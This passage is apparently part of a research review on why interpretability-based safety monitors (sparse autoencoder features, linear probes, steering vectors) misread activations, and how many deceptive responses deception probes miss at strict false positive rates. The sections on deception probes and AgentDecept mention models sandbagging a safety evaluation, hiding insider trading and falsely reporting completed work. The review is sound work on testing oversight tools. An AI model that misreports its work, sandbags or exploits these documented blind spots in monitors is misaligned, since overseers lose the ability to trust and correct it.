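They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, several hundred in all, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not solve it. First-letter features in sparser dictionaries tended to be rarely wrong when they fired but missed many cases. Those in denser dictionaries missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. None matched a linear probe trained on the same activations.

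Dangerous topics form hierarchies too. A feature that appears to cover chemical weapons could fail to activate on one nerve agent because the dictionary has a separate feature for it. Nobody has measured how often this happens with safety features, and the first-letter results can't be used to estimate it. The error would be hard to notice because a test set containing many agents would show good average detection, even though every request about that agent would read zero and go unflagged at any threshold. Reading several related features together helps only if the operator knows which features activate in place of the general one.

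### Very large activations

Some models produce a few very large activation values, often at the first token, that depend little on the text's content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) examined how these values affect a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in activations.

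This makes the usual quality score misleading. Their autoencoders for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variation, but failed to explain a third of the roughly 0.1% that lay outside the dominant direction. Whatever a safety monitor looks for is likely to be in that 0.1%, so an autoencoder can score almost perfectly while missing much of what the operator needs.

The large values also make some features unreliable. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild the dominant direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run produces a different one. These features look important because removing one upsets the balance among the rest. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much their removal harmed the language model, an average of 47 of the top 50 in the most affected models had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features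 picked at random.

Penalising strengths prevents most of this, so leaving out the penalty has a drawback. In GPT-2, adding a penalty to a TopK autoencoder raised the share of top-50 features that recurred across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan prefer to subtract the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of recurring features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

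The damage to a detector is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Delisle and Tan also fitted probes for four text-classification tasks, using the 20 features that carried the most information about the labels. In every model, average accuracy with the repaired dictionary was within one percentage point of accuracy with the original. Picking features by how well they separate labelled harmful and benign examples should therefore exclude most of the unstable ones, though picking them by their importance to the model may not.

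### The same request in a different setting

The text around a request can change which features respond, even when the request itself stays the same. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, October 2026) altered 1,000 prompts in six ways, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, placing the request inside a format template, or changing punctuation and single words, and recorded how features responded in 27 published autoencoders for eight language models. In all 27, changes to the context or the template changed the features' responses more than small edits to the wording did.

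To test how this affects a safety classifier, they trained a linear classifier on sparse autoencoder features to separate harmful from benign prompts, for one Gemma and one Llama model. They set its threshold on unaltered prompts, froze the classifier and threshold, and applied the classifier to altered versions of 300 test prompts. The AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every kind of alteration, yet between 4.2% and 9.5% of the decisions changed. These percentages include changes in both directions, so they are not miss rates.

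A small group of features accounted for much of the classifiers' error. The two classifiers used 415 and 862 features. For each prompt, Mei and Ma picked out about 20 features whose values shifted strongly and consistently when the setting changed. Restoring these to their values on the unaltered prompt reversed about 72% of the errors on altered prompts. Operators can't do this on live traffic because they have no unaltered prompt to compare with, but they can use the method beforehand to find features that react to formatting.

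The classifiers in this experiment read hundreds of features, so a rise in one could offset a fall in another. A monitor that reads a single feature lacks this protection. If it is calibrated on plain prompts but used on prompts wrapped in an application's template, the feature may respond differently than it did during calibration, starting on the first day of use.

### Feature damage under quantization

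Like probes, sparse autoencoders are usually trained on the full-precision model's activations, even when operators serve a quantized copy. Operators often judge whether the copy is good enough by its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether this check also detects damage to the features.

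Duan ran the same text through the original and the quantized model, read both with the same autoencoder, and correlated each feature's strengths in the two models across tokens. A feature "survived" if the correlation exceeded 0.9. The table shows the results for two small open models.

| Bits per weight | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: features surviving |
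|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | +1.0% | 98.3% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | +2.3% | 86.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | +14.7% | 62.4% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | +71.2% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | +371% | 14.5% |

At eight-bit precision, almost every feature survived. At seven bits, Gemma's perplexity improved, but nearly a fifth of its features did not survive. At six bits, only half the features survived, while perplexity rose by 4% on one measure and fell by 3.5% on another.

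Uniform scaling does not change correlation, so a feature whose strengths all shrank by 20% would still have a correlation of 1. The features that failed had changed less uniformly, so resetting a threshold would not fully restore them. Most still partly tracked their original strengths. At six bits, every failed Gemma feature still had a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9.

Weak features were the least likely to survive. At six bits, 5% of the quarter of Gemma features with the lowest peak strengths survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. Rare features survived as often as common ones of similar strength, or if anything somewhat more often. This is encouraging for safety monitoring, where a useful feature may fire rarely but strongly.

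Duan rounded each weight to the nearest available value, which is the simplest quantization method. Methods that control the error more carefully may change the features less. The correlations also describe single tokens, and averaging over a whole prompt could remove some of the scatter. Duan did not test a safety detector, so the table does not show how many harmful prompts a monitor would miss because of the changed features.

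### Detectors built on features compared with plain probes

Given these faults, a detector built on sparse autoencoder features needs some advantage over an ordinary linear probe to be worth using. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected it to cope better with unfamiliar attacks. They reasoned that a probe using only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

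They tested this on harmful intent in user prompts, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. It also included harmful-looking prompts with an innocent purpose, such as asking how many words a dangerous request contains. A second test set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

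The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on the best single feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data well and did well on familiar test prompts, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

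Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded information. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations, with every feature available. It scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. If these are differences in AUROC, the measure they used for the plain probe, the larger one could mean catching far fewer harmful prompts at a strict threshold. For example, if the probe's scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.999 corresponds to catching 98% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, while 0.951 corresponds to catching about 51%. These percentages are calculated from the assumed curves, not measured.

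Other comparisons gave mostly similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on many datasets. Feature-based probes did better than ordinary methods on some of them, but adding these probes to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. According to Smith and colleagues, features helped mainly when many training labels were wrong, and possibly when training data was scarce. They also report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found plain probes better at detecting deceptive behaviour.

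The most favourable result they describe comes from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who tried to detect biology-related misuse. Their feature-based classifiers had a slight advantage when they used each feature's maximum over the whole prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered. Smith and colleagues saw little benefit from this step on their task, where the model seems to gather the relevant information at the end of the user's message. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes with an attention mechanism, which learn how much weight to give each token, could achieve the same advantage without an autoencoder.

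There are fewer results at an operating point. Aswal and Hudelot's feature-based guardrail, described earlier, blocked far more than 1% of safe prompts, the rate operators often aim for. Their test used a different model and different prompts from Google DeepMind's, so it doesn't show how a plain probe would have compared.

Features were useful for checking the data used to train a probe. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating their harmful and harmless prompts just detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned the data before running their comparison, which probably helped the plain probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws without an autoencoder by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe scored highest.

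## What distorts the readings of probes and steering vectors?

Readings from linear probes and steering vectors have several sources of error, though not the shrinkage that a sparsity penalty causes in autoencoder features. Developers estimate a direction from a limited number of examples, so part of the estimate is noise. Activations that point the same way can also give different readings because they differ in length. Training settings and hardware rounding can shift the readings too.

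### Noise in an estimated steering vector

Suppose a developer computes a steering vector from n harmful and n benign examples. Each activation has d entries, and each entry varies around its class average with standard deviation σ. The true class averages are a distance δ apart. An average over n examples misses the true one slightly in every entry, and the estimated vector r̂ collects all these misses. Its expected squared length is

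E‖r̂‖² = δ² + 2dσ²/n

With d = 4,096, n = 100, σ = 1 and δ = 10, the noise term is 81.9, so the vector's length ‖r̂‖ is about √181.9 = 13.5 instead of 10. The noise also tilts the vector about 42 degrees away from the true one, in a random direction. Projecting new cases onto it separates the classes by only δ²/‖r̂‖, or 7.4. The vector's length is therefore 35% larger than the true separation, and the separation in the readings is 26% smaller.

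Classes 7.4 standard deviations apart still hardly overlap, so this monitor would lose almost no accuracy. The same noise reduces detection far more when the property is hard to read. If the classes are 3 standard deviations apart along the true direction (δ = 3), a monitor reading along that direction would catch 75% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate. A vector estimated from 100 examples per class would catch about 8%, one from 1,000 examples 44%, and one from 10,000 examples 71%. These figures assume equal noise in every direction, which real activations don't have. The loss is due to attenuation, so collecting more examples recovers it but moving the threshold does not.

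The examples used to compute the vector are also poor calibration data. Along r̂, the two training classes lie 13.5 apart, because the errors in their averages helped determine the direction. When δ = 10, the benign training examples score about 3 lower than new benign prompts. A threshold set on them for a 1% false positive rate would flag roughly three quarters of new benign prompts. The calibration set should therefore contain only prompts that were not used to compute the vector.

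Varshney corrects the vector's length by subtracting the noise term from the squared length. In simulations with 2,048 entries and 256 examples per class, true separations of 3.0 and 0.5 standard deviations gave uncorrected lengths of 5.00 and 4.03, which almost hid the sixfold difference. The corrected lengths were 2.99 and 0.44. The correction fixes the estimate of the separation but not the vector's direction, which is still wrong.

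*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports a pattern that fits the formula. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, adding examples shrank the raw difference between positive and negative activations but improved steering with the resulting vector, so a vector can be long simply because it is noisy.

### What more examples cannot fix

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025) studied steering vectors for 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from one sample to the next. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors for the same behaviour and prompt format had cosine similarities above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

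Changing the prompt format had a much larger effect. The same examples were put in seven formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or an answer already filled in, and the resulting vectors had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain such differences at these sample sizes, so the format must have changed what the vectors captured. A developer who computes a vector from multiple-choice questions and uses it to read free conversation may have a precise estimate of the wrong direction. The choice of token matters too, as results on deception will show.

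In a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Braun measured how many pairs of examples a steering vector needs before its direction stabilises. For most behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, and using 150 pairs raised this above 0.95. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, so vectors from fresh data would agree somewhat less. Behaviours whose pairs pointed in different directions needed more pairs. Such pairs also partly cancel when averaged, which shortens the vector. Its length therefore reflects both noise and consistency, and is a poor guide to either.

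### Has the direction moved?

Researchers often compare directions before and after a change to a model by taking their cosine. But two noisy estimates of the same direction will differ even if nothing has moved. Write ρ = δ/σ for the separation measured in units of the noise. If a developer splits n examples per class into halves and computes a vector from each half, Varshney shows that the expected cosine between the two is about

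1 / (1 + 4/κ),  κ = nρ²/d

This is the noise floor, and it matched simulations to within 0.0015. In the earlier case with δ = 10, splitting 200 examples per class leaves 100 per class in each half, which gives a κ of 4.9 and an expected cosine of only 0.55.

Real contrasts can be much clearer. For harmful and harmless prompts in a small Qwen model, Varshney measured ρ between 33 and 61, depending on the layer. With 256 prompts per class, the floor was between 0.978 and 0.994. The harmful prompts came from a jailbreak benchmark and the harmless ones from a general instruction set, so the two sets probably differ in more than harmfulness, and a subtler contrast would have a lower floor.

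An earlier study of compressed models reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of an original model and its quantized copy, but didn't state how many prompts it used. Varshney estimated that sampling noise alone would produce a cosine of 0.983 to 0.994 for that larger model with 256 prompts per class, and 0.996 to 0.998 with 1,024. The reported cosine could therefore be higher or lower than noise alone would produce, depending on how many prompts the study used.

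Varshney then tested against a suitable baseline, which was how well estimates from two halves of the data agreed within the quantized model. This baseline accounts for the noise that quantization adds to the estimates, because quantization error varies from prompt to prompt. The test counted a direction as rotated only if its cosine with the original direction fell below the baseline by more than twice the spread across random splits.

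| Precision | Cosine with the original refusal direction | Agreement between halves within the quantized model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.9999 | 0.983 | No movement detected |
| 4-bit | 0.965 | 0.980 | Rotated |

With 89 prompts per class, the test could miss a drop in cosine smaller than about 0.01, so the 8-bit result does not prove that the direction did not change. The study also simulated the quantization and tested only one model. If noise were equal in every direction, a cosine of 0.965 would reduce the separation by 3.5%, enough to lower a detection rate of 75% to about 71%. Readings along the original direction also shrank by about 7% on average in the 4-bit copy. Varshney did not report whether harmful and benign readings shrank equally, so it is unclear whether a new threshold could compensate.

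### The length of the activation

Even a perfectly estimated direction gives readings that depend on how long the activation is. The weighted sum in a linear probe can also be expressed as

w · h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the weights and the activation. Making an activation 10% longer without turning it raises the dot product by 10% but leaves the cosine unchanged. The constant b stays the same, so the final reading can change by more than 10%. If w · h is 6 and b is −4, the reading is 2. The longer activation gives 2.6, which is above a threshold of 2.33.

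When activation lengths vary between cases, they add variation unrelated to the property being measured. This is harder to correct than a uniform change, such as every activation becoming 10% longer, which the operator could fix by resetting the threshold. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this variation in seven models. At the last prompt token, the standard deviation of the length was 6% to 9% of its average in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in a Gemma model. In the Gemma model, it ranged from 17% for biomedical questions to 88% for scientific papers.

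Pooling over tokens exposes a monitor to larger differences in activation length. Across all prompt tokens, the standard deviation of length was between 100% and 479% of the average, largely because the first token often has a very long activation. A monitor that takes the highest dot product in a prompt may therefore be measuring the length of that activation. Length varied less across generated tokens, with a standard deviation of 11% to 21% of the average in the six models trained to follow instructions.

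Dividing each activation by its own length removes this effect. Aparin and Gaintseva compared probes trained on raw activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on length alone, using datasets for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The probes trained on length alone were close to guessing, so removing length loses little information about these properties. The scaled probes were about as accurate as the raw ones, so the varying lengths can't have reduced the raw probes' accuracy much. However, accuracy may not reveal a difference at a 1% false positive rate.

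Scaling to length 1 can also distort readings, because a few very large entries can make up most of an activation's length. Suppose the component along a probe's direction is 5, the activation's total length is about 100, and nearly all of that length comes from one unrelated entry. The cosine is 0.05. If the unrelated entry halves, the cosine rises to about 0.1, even though the component along the probe's direction is still 5.

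In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) use a more local version of this scaling. Their detectors predict when a model will call an external tool unnecessarily or fail to call one it needs. They divide each neuron's contribution by the length of its layer component's output vector at the same token. The detector therefore measures the neuron's share of that output, so a uniform increase in the output doesn't change the reading.

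### Standardised inputs

To standardise activations, a developer subtracts each entry's average over the training data and divides by that entry's standard deviation. This differs from dividing by length, although people call both normalisation. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) standardises activations so that a few entries with large variation don't dominate training. It then divides each of the probe's weights by the corresponding entry's standard deviation, so that the probe can read raw activations and produce identical scores.

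This equivalence means that standardising does not protect a monitor after deployment. The averages and standard deviations are constants from the training data, so if live activations become longer or their average moves, the readings change as they would in any linear probe. Recomputing the constants on live traffic would give a different probe, which would need its own threshold.

Scaling also affects comparisons between probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), cosines between the unscaled probe directions of a base model and its successor ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the data split. A few very large entries dominated the comparison. Expressing both directions in the same standardised units gave much more stable cosines.

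### How regularization compresses a probe's outputs

A probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly separate almost any 1,000 labelled activations, even if the labels are random. Logistic regression then has no best finite solution, because doubling the weights always moves the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1. Developers prevent this with regularization, a penalty on large weights. The usual form adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training error, and a larger λ keeps the weights smaller.

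The effect appears in a probe with a single input, equal to +1 for every harmful example and −1 for every benign one, with equal numbers of each. Training with λ = 0.01 gives a weight of 3.36, and the probe assigns harmful examples a 0.97 probability of being harmful. That probability falls to 0.84 with λ = 0.1 and to 0.60 with λ = 1. As with any rescaling, a threshold set on each probe's own benign readings would work equally well for all three, but a fixed cutoff of 0.9 would catch every harmful example with the weakest penalty and none with the other two.

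When a probe has many inputs, the penalty changes the direction of the weights as well as their size. A very strong penalty makes the probe point along the difference between the class averages, like a steering vector. In practice, rankings often change little. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to detect false statements by language models. Varying the regularization setting by a factor of 10,000 changed AUROC by at most 0.8%. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of image models for pathology, comparisons of how well probes separated the classes held up across settings, but comparisons of how well their probabilities matched reality did not.

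Tuning a probe's penalty on validation data makes its direction more repeatable. When Gao, Zhu and colleagues repeatedly removed 20% of the training data and refitted their probes, the typical cosine between the resulting directions was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. The difference of class means was even more repeatable, but its accuracy was on average four percentage points lower than the tuned probe's, even at the best layer.

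A probe's probabilities can be very inaccurate even when it ranks examples well. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes classified medical statements as correct or incorrect. Their predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.34 on average. Platt scaling, which refits a slope and an offset, reduced the gap to 0.135. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of the text. Regularization alone can't cause this variation, because it gives one set of weights for all styles.

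### The same probe under different numerical settings

Operators rarely run a model exactly as it ran when they trained the probe. Servers process requests in batches of varying size, which can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can slightly change the result. The number format also affects the result. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether these differences change a probe's decisions.

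The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, batches of 4, 8 and 16, and three number formats (32-bit, float16 and bfloat16). Khatri trained 768 probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews or detect spam text messages, then compared their decisions on the same inputs across settings. The table shows how many decisions changed between two runs of the same model.

| Where the probe read | All cases | Cases where both runs produced the same text | Cases where the text differed |
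|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

In the first row, both runs had processed identical prompts, and the last two columns sort cases by whether their later text matched. With bfloat16, changing the batch size moved activations by roughly 1% of their length, which rarely affected a probe's decision but had more effect on the model's choice of words. When two possible next words were almost equally likely, rounding could determine which one the model chose, and the text then diverged. By the 20th token, changing the batch size in bfloat16 had led to different tokens in 25% of cases. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered neither the text nor any of 201,960 probe decisions.

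For a monitor, these changes are mostly noise rather than bias. At the 20th token, 6,671 decisions changed from negative to positive and 6,813 changed the other way. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate moved by at most 0.34 percentage points. Much of the turnover does not show up in accuracy, which moved by only 0.31 points on average at that token. An investigator who regenerates a flagged response could therefore get a different verdict even though the monitor's overall detection rate is nearly unchanged.

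Sentiment and spam are easier to classify than most safety properties, and Khatri expects safety probes at strict thresholds to be more sensitive. Production servers also use larger batches.

One setting, float16 storage, caused complete failure in the Gemma model. Some activations exceeded the format's maximum of about 65,500, and from the middle layers onwards every stored activation became an invalid value. In standard computer arithmetic, testing whether an invalid value is at or above a threshold returns false. A monitor built on that test would raise no alarms, so operators need a separate check for invalid readings.

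### When a reading triggers steering

Some systems use a reading to decide whether to intervene in the model. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes conditional activation steering, which compares an activation with a vector representing the triggering condition and adds a steering vector only if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. *GAPS* (2026) lists related methods, including one that scales the intervention by a probe's output.

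A biased reading can make such a system intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should. In the earlier example, a drop of 0.5 in every reading cut detection from 75% to 57%. If detection triggered a vector that makes the model refuse, the system would fail to apply it to 43% of harmful requests instead of 25%. If readings were too high, the system would apply the vector to ordinary requests.

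The harm from a false trigger depends on the intervention. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) reports a test of a steering vector on speech models that listen while they talk. The vector was meant to be added when a user interrupted, but the researchers also added it at random wrong moments. Answer quality declined gradually as false triggers became more frequent. A false trigger for refusal would probably do more harm, since the user would get no answer.

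When readings are accurate, selective steering can work well. Ke and colleagues steered only when their detectors predicted a tool-use error. Across six models, the rate of unnecessary tool calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct use of needed tools rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. They chose the detection threshold and steering strength together on validation data, then fixed both. If the readings later shifted, that strength would be applied to different cases from those it was chosen for.

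### How readings and vector lengths change the dose

A reading can also set the strength of the intervention. Gao, Zhu and colleagues use a rule that adds just enough of a unit-length vector to bring the probe's reading to a target:

strength = (target − reading) / ‖w‖

The system steers only if the reading is on the wrong side of the target. Suppose a probe for harmful intent reads 3, the target is −2, and ‖w‖ is 0.5. The strength is −10, so the system subtracts ten units of the vector. If a shift lowers the reading to 2, the system subtracts only eight. The unshifted reading would then end at −1 instead of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27 instead of the intended 0.12.

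Rescaling is no longer harmless here. If heavier regularization halves w and b, the probe reads 1.5 and ‖w‖ is 0.25. With the same target of −2, the strength becomes −14, a 40% larger intervention on the same activation. Recalibrating a threshold compensates for rescaling, but a target defined as a fixed probability does not.

The length of an estimated vector causes a similar problem. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately kept the length that the data produced, so the same multiplier gives different strengths for different vectors. In the example at the start of this section, adding the full 13.5-unit vector pushes activations by about 10 units in the true direction and about 9 in random directions. Correcting only the vector's length, by scaling it to 10, weakens the intended push to 7.4 units and still leaves 6.7 units of random movement.

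The right strength for a steering vector also depends on the length of the activations it is added to, because a fixed amount turns short activations more. Adding 10 units at a right angle turns an activation of length 50 by about 11 degrees and one of length 100 by about 6. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a Qwen model with longer activations needed larger multipliers than a Llama model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction of each activation's length.

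Scaling a steering vector by activation length can make the steering too strong. When Varshney used this method to induce refusal, a multiplier of 1 made the model refuse almost all harmless prompts, but a multiplier of 4 produced no refusals. At 4, the model may have stopped producing coherent text, but Varshney did not check this. Bas and Novak also found that the intended behaviour rose and then fell as they increased the strength, while coherence fell throughout.

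Even a well-chosen steering strength may not have the intended effect. Braun and colleagues found that steering moved about a third of test cases in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% by behaviour. It worked better where positive and negative activations were well separated relative to their spread. Bas and Novak found no relationship between steering success and the raw difference between the two groups (a correlation of −0.045 across 50 behaviours), but that measure does not account for spread. Before deployment, a developer can measure how much the two groups overlap along the vector, preferably on examples not used to compute it.

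## How much deception is missed at a usable false positive rate?

Researchers have reported deception probes that catch from under 20% to 99% of cases at thresholds intended to give a 1% false positive rate. Some of that range comes from where they set the threshold, and some from probes whose direction fits one kind of deception but not another, which changing the threshold can't fix. Researchers also differ on which responses they label deceptive, so the same answer may count as a miss in one study and as honest in another.

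### The Apollo Research probes

The highest figures come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. In one training set, each true statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers supplied the start of the statement as the model's own reply ("The blue whale is the...") and left out the ending. The reply's words were the same in both versions, so the probe could learn only what the instruction had changed. A second training set consisted of responses to simple role-play scenarios.

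The test scenarios gave the same model something to hide. In one, it played a trading agent that had to explain to its manager a trade it had made on an insider's tip. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). A role-play set cast it as characters with a reason to lie. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

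A 1% false positive rate on unrelated chat is weak evidence of how often a probe will flag honest answers in tense or fictional settings. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with the same pair of instructions on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that it flagged many harmless fiction-writing examples.

The threshold was also wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the reported performance only by using the threshold in the released code, which differs from the one described in the original paper. The paper's method averages the token scores in each calibration response and sets the threshold so that 1% of responses exceed it. The code instead pools the token scores from all responses and takes the 99th percentile. Correcting this lowered detection on the role-play set from 96% to 73.2%, so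 the share of missed cases rose from 4% to 27%. Missed cases matter as much when a score decides which responses a reviewer sees as when it blocks them. Cooney and colleagues give a corrected figure only for role-play, so the effect on the insider-trading and sandbagging results is unknown.

### Why token scores and response scores have different tails

Suppose the score of token j in response i is

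s_ij = m_i + e_ij

where m_i is the general level of the response and e_ij is the scatter of individual tokens around it. Averaging over n tokens leaves m_i alone but reduces independent scatter by a factor of √n. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 1, a 200-token average has a scatter of only 0.07. With every response at level 0, the 99th percentile is 2.33 for tokens and 0.16 for responses.

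Cooney and colleagues found that correcting the pooled threshold lowered detection. The role-play scores had not changed, so the correct threshold was higher than the pooled one, which had therefore flagged more than 1% of the calibration responses. Without some other effect, the pooled threshold would have been too high, and correcting it would have raised detection.

Differences in response length could explain this. In a pool of tokens, a 200-token response has 40 times the weight of a five-token one, but in a list of response scores the two count equally. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 harmless responses have 200 tokens each, with token scores scattered around 0, and the other 20 have five tokens each, with token scores scattered around 3. The short responses supply only 100 of the 196,100 tokens, so the pooled 99th percentile stays at about 2.34. But they make up 2% of the responses, and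 averaging brings the scores of all the long responses close to 0, so the tenth-highest response score falls in the middle of the short group, at about 3.

In this example, the pooled threshold flags about 19 of the 1,000 responses instead of 10. If deceptive responses average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the pooled threshold catches 95% of them and the correct threshold catches 84%. Rare, very high token scores concentrated in a few responses could have the same effect as short answers. Cooney and colleagues don't establish which of these happened with the real probe.

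Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noticed that the threshold was unstable. Small changes, such as reading a different layer, produced large changes in detection. The corrected 73.2% therefore applies to one configuration, and another layer could give quite a different result.

### Agents that misreport their work

Some of the lowest figures come from *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 477 everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping. Each task puts some pressure on the agent, such as a failing tool or a notice from a supposed authority. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

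Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a different, open model, and trained probes on its activations. Some of the training transcripts were synthetic, because real examples of concealment and evasive wording were scarce. They scored each test transcript by the highest score of any token in the agent's own text. The table gives the results on real transcripts from Gemini agents.

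| Target | Deceptive transcripts | AUROC | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 2% FPR | Caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| False claims, concealment or evasive wording | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

If scores for deceptive and non-deceptive cases followed normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would mean catching 71% of deceptive cases at a 1% false positive rate. The probe caught seven of 37 (19%). At a 2% false positive rate it caught 14 more, for a total of 57%, so a small shift in the scores could greatly change the detection rate. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 34% at the 1% rate and from 41% to 71% at the 2% rate.

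The two rates also count different things. The false positive rate is a share of neutral turns, which are single steps in a task, while the detection rate is a share of whole transcripts. A transcript has many turns, so more than 2% of honest transcripts might set off the alarm at the 2% threshold. The AUROC puts a limit on this if it compares the same transcript scores. Every flagged honest transcript outranks every missed deceptive one, which gives

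FPR × (1 − TPR) ≤ 1 − AUROC

For false claims at the 2% threshold, the right side is 0.021 and the share of missed cases is 0.432, so at most 0.021 / 0.432 ≈ 4.9% of honest transcripts were flagged.

Zhang and colleagues' probe ranked most deceptive transcripts above most honest ones, but a few neutral turns scored as high as many of the deceptions. Nothing suggests that the threshold was in the wrong place, and moving it would only exchange misses for false alarms. An operator who needs a strict threshold would have to separate those neutral turns from the deceptions better. The experiment also used one model to read text that another had written, so it doesn't test whether a deceiving agent's own activations would reveal its deception.

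### Directions that do not transfer

Resetting a probe's threshold corrects a misplaced threshold, but it can't help when AUROC falls because the probe's direction doesn't fit a new kind of deception.

Both faults can occur together. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender that the model uses in translations but denies when asked, and retrained the Apollo probe for each model. Compared with prompted lies on the same base models, median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, and median balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. At the intended 1% false positive rate, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean the probe catches 5% of the lies. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold, so moving the threshold could recover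 about half the loss, but it would also flag nearly a third of honest responses. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe would still catch only about 9% of lies.

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was also at chance when Cooney and colleagues merely prompted a model to keep the gender secret, so fine-tuning was not the only cause. Their own probe, which reads the activation where the model answers the question "did you lie?", did better on the prompted version (0.85) than on the fine-tuned models overall (0.65).

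When a probe misses deception, the activations may still contain the information needed to detect it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play data using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading test and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the test scenarios reached AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950 using only 100 directions taken from the role-play data.

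Yoo and Skapars then searched for a smaller set of those directions on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer to new scenarios. Using between 8 and 15 directions raised one score from 0.706 to 0.929 and the other from 0.606 to 0.832, but the search used labelled examples from the new scenarios. When a language model chose directions from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without any data from those scenarios, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

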